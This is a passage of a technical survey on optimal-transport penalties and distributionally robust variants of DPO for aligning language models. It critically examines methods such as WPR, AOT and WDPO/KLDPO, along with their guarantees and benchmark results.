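Computing the exact Wasserstein distance between two given policies requires solving a linear program, which is slow when there are many responses. The usual remedy is to subtract 1/λ times the entropy of the transport plan from its transport cost. This gives the Sinkhorn distance, which Sinkhorn's algorithm computes by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. A smaller λ gives more smoothing. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) uses the same entropy term to make a wider range of robust optimisation problems tractable.

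With this penalty, each reference response no longer moves to a single destination. Song and colleagues show that its probability spreads over all y′ in proportion to

exp(λ·r(y′)/β − λ·c(y, y′)).

Every response therefore keeps some probability if all costs are finite. The table shows the optimum for β = 1 and C at a distance of 5. The last column gives the optimum when all three rewards are equal.

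| Smoothing | Rewards 0, 1, 4 | Equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | (0.313, 0.558, 0.129) | (0.592, 0.394, 0.014) |
| λ = 10 | (0.006, 0.984, 0.010) | (0.895, 0.095, 0.010) |
| None | (0, 0.99, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) |

Even with equal rewards, which give no reason to leave the reference policy, the optimum at λ = 1 moves a third of A's probability to B. This happens because the smoothed distance is smallest at a blurred copy of the reference policy, where nearby responses have more equal probabilities. The penalty therefore keeps the policy near this blurred copy, which differs little from the reference policy when λ is large.

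Smoothing also makes an implied reward possible in principle. The smoothed distance equals the maximum, over two functions φ and ψ, of

E_π[φ] + E_ref[ψ] − (1/λ)·Σ exp(λ(φ(y) + ψ(y′) − c(y, y′))).

At the maximum, φ(y) is, up to a constant, the rate at which the distance rises as the policy moves a little probability onto y. It plays the same role as f'(u) for an f-divergence, and the implied reward is βφ(y) plus a constant that cancels within a preference pair. However, f'(u) can be computed from the two models' probabilities for one response, while φ(y) depends on both full distributions, so a DPO-style loss would require solving a transport problem over every possible response.

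### From responses to tokens

Na and colleagues make the problem manageable by applying the penalty one token at a time. This doesn't change a KL penalty, because the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. The KL divergence between response distributions therefore equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between next-token distributions, with prefixes drawn from the policy.

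A Wasserstein distance between whole responses doesn't split into token-level distances. Suppose the reference policy produces "not bad" and the trained policy produces "quite good". A distance between whole responses could treat these as paraphrases. The token-level version first penalises replacing "not" with "quite", then compares the two policies' predictions after "quite", so it never compares "bad" with "good". It can also penalise a change too little. "Safe" and "unsafe" may have similar embeddings, in which case swapping them adds only a small penalty even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

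The sum of token distances also differs from the distance between whole responses because of the order in which information arrives. Suppose one model always begins with "Well" and then says "yes" or "no" with equal probability. A second model says "Well yes" half the time and "Well, no" the other half. The Wasserstein distance between their response distributions is half the distance that a comma adds, but in the second model the presence or absence of the comma already determines the answer. *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (2020) describes such pairs as close in Wasserstein distance but very different as stochastic processes.

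The adapted, or nested, Wasserstein distance corrects this by excluding plans that use later tokens to decide where earlier ones go. In the example, it adds half the distance between "yes" and "no". *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (2025) motivates the adapted distance by noting that in many sequential decision problems, the best achievable result can jump when the ordinary Wasserstein distance changes only slightly. The adapted distance does split into steps, because it can be computed backwards from the last step by dynamic programming, as *Nested Optimal Transport Distances* (2025) explains. But a language model has far too many prefixes to compare the continuations of every pair, as this computation would require.

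### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), introduced by Na and colleagues, weights the replacement of one token with another by the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. These embeddings are taken from the supervised model and stay fixed. After each prefix, the Sinkhorn algorithm computes φ for the next token. WPR then subtracts βφ from the reward, where a KL penalty would subtract β times the log-ratio, and ordinary PPO trains the policy.

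The paper presents this as equivalent to penalising the distance itself, up to a constant. But the supposed constant contains ψ, which changes with the policy. This is harmless for a single token choice, because φ is exactly the derivative that the gradient needs, but it matters over a whole response. Adding a number to every φ and subtracting it from every ψ leaves the distance unchanged, so the level of φ is arbitrary and can differ from prefix to prefix. PPO counts later penalties towards the value of earlier tokens, so these arbitrary levels enter the training signal. The paper's formula for φ also has a minus sign that is inconsistent with its proof. The code presumably has the right sign, since the penalties it computed rose with the KL penalty.

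Two approximations reduce the computation. Each token has finite transport costs only to its 512 nearest neighbours, and each distribution keeps only its 128 most likely tokens and the sampled one, with a dummy entry for the remaining probability. Training time for Gemma-2B rose by 2.5%, from 4.48 to 4.59 hours per 1,000 steps. Peak memory rose more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

Na and colleagues compared seven penalties on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's dialogue data (HH-RLHF), choosing the best of eight values of β for each. GPT-4o judged 250 pairs of responses per comparison, so each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

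| Penalty | TL;DR, against supervised model | TL;DR, against reverse KL | HH-RLHF, against supervised model | HH-RLHF, against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| α = 0.5 | 72.4% | 30.4% | 79.2% | 52.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
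| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

Tuning β makes this comparison fairer than many of the earlier ones, but every f-divergence except reverse KL was still at a serious disadvantage. The penalties went into the reward as f(u)/u, which drops part of the gradient for those divergences, as the earlier analysis of PPO showed. With chi-squared, a token that the policy makes 100 times less likely than the reference model does should get a bonus of about 2β in the paper's scaling, but it gets a penalty of 98β. Na and colleagues attribute the poor results of forward KL and total variation to exploding probability ratios, but the missing term probably contributed. Only the comparison between Wasserstein and reverse KL is useful for judging the penalties themselves.

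WPR's lead in that comparison was smaller on other models. It beat reverse KL 53.2% of the time on Gemma-7B and 56.0% of the time on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. On the APPS programming benchmark, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% of problems on the first attempt with WPR and 8.32% with reverse KL. On MT-Bench, where the f-divergences did better than reverse KL, WPR scored 4.27 and the α-divergence 4.26.

The result on summaries also depended on how many iterations the Sinkhorn algorithm ran. WPR beat reverse KL 32.8% of the time with 5 iterations, 60.8% with 10, and 53.6% with 30. If the benefit came from an accurate Wasserstein distance, 30 iterations should have done at least as well as 10.

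### Does the penalty respond to meaning?

The Wasserstein and KL penalties mostly rose and fell together during training, with a correlation of 0.917. Na and colleagues also checked whether a lower penalty went with greater similarity in meaning between the trained and reference policies' responses, as measured automatically by BERTScore. On summaries, the correlation was 0.22 for Wasserstein and 0.17 for KL. On dialogue, it was 0.17 and 0.02. The correlations were higher for Wasserstein but weak for both penalties. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance raised the win rate against reverse KL to 64.4%, but the increase was within the margin of error. A more direct test would shuffle the embeddings among the tokens. If WPR still beat KL, its advantage would not come from the tokens' meanings.

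*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a related method, shows that a transport loss can help even when the distances it assigns between tokens have little to do with meaning. It adds a Wasserstein term to fine-tuning losses such as DPO's. The term measures how far the model's token distribution is from a fixed target, so it fits the model to that target instead of penalizing it for leaving the reference policy. The distance between two tokens is the difference between the lengths of their embedding vectors. Two tokens with very different meanings are therefore at distance zero if their vectors have equal length, even if those vectors point in opposite directions.

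A further problem is that the target is close to uniform over the vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues construct it by subtracting each token's frequency in rejected responses from its frequency in preferred ones, adding a constant to make every number non-negative, and normalising. Because the differences sum to zero, a token that is equally common in both gets a probability of exactly 1/n, where n is the vocabulary size. Most tokens are rare in both kinds of response, so their differences are near zero and their probabilities are close to 1/n.

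Even so, the method made attacks on harmlessness-trained models less successful. The success rate of one attack fell from 25.75% to 16.92% on Llama-3.2-3B trained with DPO, and the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 53.44% to 49.15% on Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning. These gains are hard to attribute to semantic distances, given how the method defines its costs.

### Comparing rewards instead of texts

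Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) compares the distribution of log(π/π_ref) over preferred responses with its distribution over rejected ones (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024, *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*). These are distributions of single numbers, so the distance between two points is just a difference, and AOT doesn't need a distance between texts. AOT trains the model to separate preferred from rejected responses, as do the losses that estimate a divergence between good and bad responses.

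The goal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that every quantile of the preferred distribution is at least as high as the same quantile of the rejected one: the median is at least as high as the median, the top decile as the top decile, and so on. AOT penalises violations with a decreasing convex function h of the gap between quantiles, such as the logistic loss. For convex h, the average of h over all quantiles is the solution of an optimal transport problem, and in one dimension sorting solves it. The training program sorts the n preferred values u and the n rejected values v in a batch, matches them by rank, and computes

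(1/n)·Σ h(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎).

Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, surveys methods that extend this shortcut to many dimensions by projecting the data onto lines.

Suppose three preferred responses have values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the rejected responses to the same prompts have values 0, 1 and −2. In the second pair, the rejected response has the higher value. After sorting, the preferred values are −1, 0.5 and 2 and the rejected values are −2, 0 and 1. Each preferred value now exceeds the rejected value of the same rank, so dominance holds. The average logistic loss is 0.78 when we compare the original pairs, as DPO does, and 0.37 when we compare by rank. Sorting gives the lowest loss of any matching, so the loss for this version of AOT is never higher than DPO's on the same values.

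In exchange, AOT can use unpaired data, where each prompt has only one response and a label of good or bad. But the normaliser log Z(x), which cancels in DPO, doesn't cancel when the sorting step matches responses to different prompts, so dominance in log(π/π_ref) is not the same as dominance in reward. A paired version of AOT instead compares the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one with the reference policy's log-odds.

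Melnyk and colleagues prove that the learned policy's expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of samples of each kind. The proof assumes that h and log(π/π_ref) are bounded, that log(π/π_ref) changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and that the parameters lie in a bounded set. If some policy achieves dominance and h(t) is t² for negative t and zero otherwise, the violation of dominance shrinks to zero at this rate.

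That last result is weaker than it sounds, because an algorithm that learned nothing would also satisfy it. The reference policy's log-ratios are all zero, so the two distributions have equal quantiles, which is enough for dominance. The logistic loss, which Melnyk and colleagues found to work best in practice, rewards further separation, but the theorem then bounds only the loss, not the quality of the responses.

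The experiments used AOT to train Merlinite-7B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

| Method | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 53.9 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 52.0 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 52.3 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 53.1 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 51.8 |

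(IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one.) Larger batches improved AOT's AlpacaEval score, as expected, since a batch of a few responses gives only a rough estimate of the quantiles. An outside comparison in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) found a much smaller advantage, with AOT scoring 28.55 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 27.91. According to Mroueh in *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, AOT is now part of TRL, a popular library for training language models, so it is at least easy to try.

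### Guarantees

Song and colleagues prove the strongest results for a Wasserstein penalty on policies. If the estimated values of actions are accurate, no update makes the policy worse. If the penalty strength also falls to zero over time, the expected reward converges to the highest possible value. The convergence proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and a policy with a separate probability for every action in every state. More importantly, the penalty limits the distance between successive policies, not the distance from a fixed reference policy. Converging to the highest possible reward is desirable if the reward is right, but the usual penalty toward a fixed reference is meant to prevent it when the reward model is flawed.

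There appear to be no published bounds on regret, the amount of preference data needed, or overoptimisation for RLHF with a Wasserstein penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Na and colleagues prove none, and they believe their method is the first to use a smoothed Wasserstein penalty over a language model's tokens in reinforcement learning. The fast rates that other researchers have proved for strongly convex penalties don't carry over to the unsmoothed distance, because it is piecewise linear in the policy when the set of responses is finite.

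A crude guarantee still holds if the estimated reward is within e of the true reward for every response. The policy that is optimal for the estimate then falls short of the optimum on the true penalised objective by at most 2e. But the estimate must be accurate even for responses the reference policy never produces, because the penalty lets probability move to them. Data from the reference policy can't provide that accuracy without a further assumption, such as that similar responses have similar rewards.

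The smoothed distance is more promising because its entropy term makes it strongly convex in the policy, with parameter 1/λ, and Lee and colleagues' online analysis requires a strongly convex penalty. Their regret bound therefore seems to extend to a smoothed Wasserstein penalty on whole responses, with a constant proportional to λ. Nobody seems to have worked out this extension in detail, and it would not cover WPR, which sums separate penalties for each token.

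## Can a divergence protect against preference data from the wrong population?

The sample-size guarantees assume that the people who label the data have the same preferences as the people who will use the model. If they don't, collecting more data from the same labellers won't help. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a general method for this problem. It trains for the worst distribution Q whose divergence from the observed distribution of comparisons P is at most a chosen radius ρ.

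A divergence can be used to limit how far the users' comparisons are assumed to differ from the training data. Training then minimises the worst-case average loss over all distributions within a radius ρ of that data. If the users' comparisons lie within this radius, their average loss can't exceed that worst-case value. When the loss is DPO's, it still includes the KL penalty towards the reference policy. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this approach with robust control, which guards against errors in a model of how a system behaves.

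### Two groups of labellers

Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from a group on which the policy's average loss is 0.2, and 10% from a group on which it is 1.0. The overall average is 0.28. If Q gives the second group a weight of q and changes nothing within the groups, its KL divergence from the data is

q·log(q/0.1) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/0.9).

A radius of 0.1 lets q rise to 0.257, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.41. Training at this weight treats the second group as if it had supplied about a quarter of the data. With the same radius, total variation lets q reach only 0.2. Chi-squared allows 0.234, or 0.195 if its definition omits the factor of ½, so the effect of a radius depends on the exact definition of its divergence.

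This calculation requires a record of which group labelled each pair. Most robust versions of DPO don't have one, so their worst case is more severe because it can put extra weight on any comparison with a high loss. Suppose everyone compares the same two responses, and the first group prefers A 80% of the time, while the second prefers it 20% of the time. A wins 74% of all comparisons, and the DPO optimum implies the same preference. If the worst case can reweight only whole groups, a KL radius of 0.1 lowers the implied preference to 65%. If it can reweight individual comparisons, the same radius lowers it to 53%. Above a radius of 0.131, the neighbourhood includes an even split, so the robust optimum gives A and B equal implied rewards and the policy keeps its reference odds. Allowing for more error in the data therefore has much the same effect as a stricter penalty on moving away from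 the reference policy.

A high loss also doesn't always indicate a neglected group. Mislabelled pairs and pairs on which people split evenly have high losses too. For an even split, the average loss can't go below 0.69 under any policy, compared with 0.33 for a 90/10 split. Robust training gives extra weight to both kinds of pair, even if the users are just like the labellers.

### Reweighting pairs or moving them

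A KL or chi-squared neighbourhood only reweights the dataset, so no radius will add a Swahili prompt if the dataset has none. A Wasserstein neighbourhood can add one, but someone has to define the distance between two comparisons. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this distance may not reflect what people regard as similar.

In the simplest case, only the label changes. *TPO* (2026), which treats shifts in labels, prompts and group weights separately, derives the resulting loss for a fixed pair of responses. Let m be the margin by which the preferred response's implied reward exceeds the other's. Flipping the label raises the DPO loss by exactly m. If the label can be flipped with probability up to ρ, the worst case adds ρ·m to the loss whenever m is positive. This loss has its minimum at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. Plain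 DPO's loss on a single label has no minimum, so training keeps increasing m.

### Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) applies the robust objective to DPO with two choices of neighbourhood. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) limits the Wasserstein distance between Q and P, and KL DPO (KLDPO) limits KL(Q || P). Each data point is a prompt, two responses and a label. Both objectives are hard to optimise directly because there are no samples from the worst-case Q, so the algorithms use approximations.

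KLDPO uses the fact that the worst-case distribution weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), for some temperature τ. In the two-group example, τ = 0.70 corresponds to the radius of 0.1, while τ = 0.1 would give the second group 99.7% of the weight. The right τ for a given radius depends on the current losses, but the algorithm keeps τ fixed, so the radius changes as the policy learns. In the experiments with the larger Llama models, τ was 0.005 or 0.01. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight, so one or two pairs could dominate a batch of 128.

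WDPO adds a gradient penalty to the DPO loss:

ρ₀·√(average of ‖∇_z loss‖²),

where z is the data point. If small changes to the data can raise the loss quickly, the worst nearby distribution is much worse than the observed one. The theorem behind this approximation requires a radius that shrinks like 1/√n. That suits sampling error, which fades as the dataset grows, but not a lasting difference between populations.

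The code departs further from the theory. Tokens are discrete, so it takes the gradient with respect to their embeddings. It also drops the square root, because small batches made the original penalty too noisy. Xu and colleagues justify this with the inequality √x ≤ x, which fails for x between 0 and 1. More seriously, the gradient covers the text but not the label, so the penalty makes the model less sensitive to small changes in wording but does not account for other people who might prefer the other response.

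### How much data the robust versions need

Xu and colleagues prove their guarantees for log-linear policies, where π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). The features ψ are known and have length at most 1, and θ has length at most B. The difference between the two responses' features must also vary in every direction, with a mean square of at least λ, under every distribution in the neighbourhood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between WDPO's parameters and the robust optimum for the full population is then at most

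K·√(8·log(2/δ)) / (γλ√n),

where K = log(1 + e^(4βB)) and γ = β²·σ(4βB)·σ(−4βB).

The distance itself shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. KLDPO has the same rate, but its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. Even WDPO's constant is large. With β = 0.1, B = 1 and ten features, λ can't exceed 0.4, so at 95% confidence it takes about 1.7 million comparisons for the bound to drop below 4, the largest possible squared distance.

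The condition on λ also limits the radius. If a KL neighbourhood is large enough to include a distribution with all its weight on one pair, the features under that distribution vary in only one direction, so λ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, point out a gap in the proof. The proof shows that the estimated loss is accurate for any one policy fixed in advance, then applies this result to the learned policy, which depends on the data. They supply the missing step for their own method, DRO-REBEL, which builds on REBEL, an algorithm that uses least squares to fit changes in log-probability to differences in numerical reward.

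Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation and bound a different error, the amount by which the worst-case loss exceeds its minimum. In the table, d is the number of features, and the rates omit logarithmic factors and constants.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | None | Squared parameter error | d/n |
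| WDPO and KLDPO | Wasserstein, KL | Squared parameter error | 1/√n, with a gap in the proof |
| DRO-REBEL | Chi-squared | Squared parameter error | √(d/n) |
| DRO-REBEL | Wasserstein, KL | Squared parameter error | d/n, under further conditions |
| Robust DPO of Mandal and colleagues | Total variation | Excess worst-case loss | n^(−1/4), counting every pair drawn in training |

The missing d in the second row is misleading because λ can be at most 4/d. Sahu and Wells also claim the d/n rate for WDPO and KLDPO in their introduction, but they later call it a conjecture, as they do for chi-squared.

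All these rates concern how fast training finds the robust optimum. They don't help a developer decide which neighbourhood contains the future users.

### Tests on shifted preferences

In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that weighted a text's anger at 0.1 and its fear at 0.9. They then scored the trained models with other weights. DPO did best near the training weights but got worse as anger gained weight, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level. When the score is a weighted average, staying level across weights means only that the model's texts are about as angry as they are fearful. A model that had learned less from the preferences might show a similar pattern, and the comparison doesn't include the untrained model.

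They also trained Llama models on pairs made up of the best and worst of ten responses, according to the reward model ArmoRM. The table shows results on instruction following (IFEval), hard mathematics (MATH) and multi-step reasoning (MUSR).

| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
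| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO's gains are large, but the 8B model's score of 0.03 on MATH after DPO is suspicious, since the 1B model scored 0.08. DPO probably damaged the 8B model, and KLDPO may only have done less damage. The table has no scores from before training, so we can't check this. The tests also measure skills rather than another population's preferences.

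Sahu and Wells trained models on similar data and tested them on Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, which they had not used in training. They measured how often training had shifted a model towards the preferred response. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 72.1% for DPO, 73.5% for WDPO and 74.1% for KLDPO. Plain REBEL scored 73.8%, and its robust versions scored 76.1% with Wasserstein, 76.4% with KL and 77.3% with chi-squared. The methods ranked in the same order on the 8B model. Robustness seems to help a little, but each figure has a reported uncertainty of more than one percentage point, so the ranking of Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared is unclear.

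### Choosing the radius

Developers can't measure the distance to a population they haven't sampled, so they have to guess the radius or tune it on some other shift. Too large a radius can lower accuracy. With total variation and a radius of ρ, the worst case moves a share ρ of the weight in a batch from the lowest-loss pairs to the highest-loss pair. At ρ = 1, training uses only the highest-loss pair in each batch. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B and tested how well they ranked pairs on RewardBench. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1. The small gain at 0.2 is within the margin of error.

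Their robust DPO tolerated much larger radii. On MT-Bench, which differs from the training data, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. But accuracy on test data from the training distribution also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1. Protection against a shift should reduce accuracy when there is no shift, so the improvement probably came partly from another effect, such as more training on difficult pairs.

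Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that doubting the whole dataset is too conservative, because developers control the prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, doubts only the labels. If a share q of labellers prefer the first response, the worst case can use any share p with

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

This is a chi-squared neighbourhood, defined without the factor of ½. Unlike WDPO and KLDPO, it needs no approximation, because it has an exact solution, p = q ± √(ρq(1 − q)), cut off at 0 and 1. But with ρ = 0.1, any split closer than about 65/35 becomes a tie, so the policy would learn nothing from a 60/40 preference. If each pair has a single label, q is 0 or 1 and the method is identical to DPO, unless the developer smooths the labels first.

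Kim and colleagues tested the method on a task where Llama-3-8B writes reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. DrDPO is an earlier robust variant of DPO.

| Labels | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% flipped | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

With correct labels, robustness lowered DPO-PRO's score by about 20 points. Both robust methods did better with corrupted labels than with correct ones. Robustness can't explain that, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

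On the UltraFeedback preference pairs, the loss in performance was smaller. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO won 43.8% of comparisons without label noise, and DPO-PRO won between 40.3% and 43.2%, depending on the radius. When 60% of the labels were flipped, DPO won 27.0% and DPO-PRO won between 28.0% and 29.0%. Most labels are wrong in that setting, so a method could gain simply by learning less from them.

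*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) also argues that robust methods are too conservative. It applies KL and chi-squared neighbourhoods to spans of tokens within responses, and reports better results than PPO or DPO on shifted mathematics and coding tests. This may be useful when a model makes its mistakes in a few steps of a long answer, but reweighting those steps doesn't add the preferences of people missing from the data.
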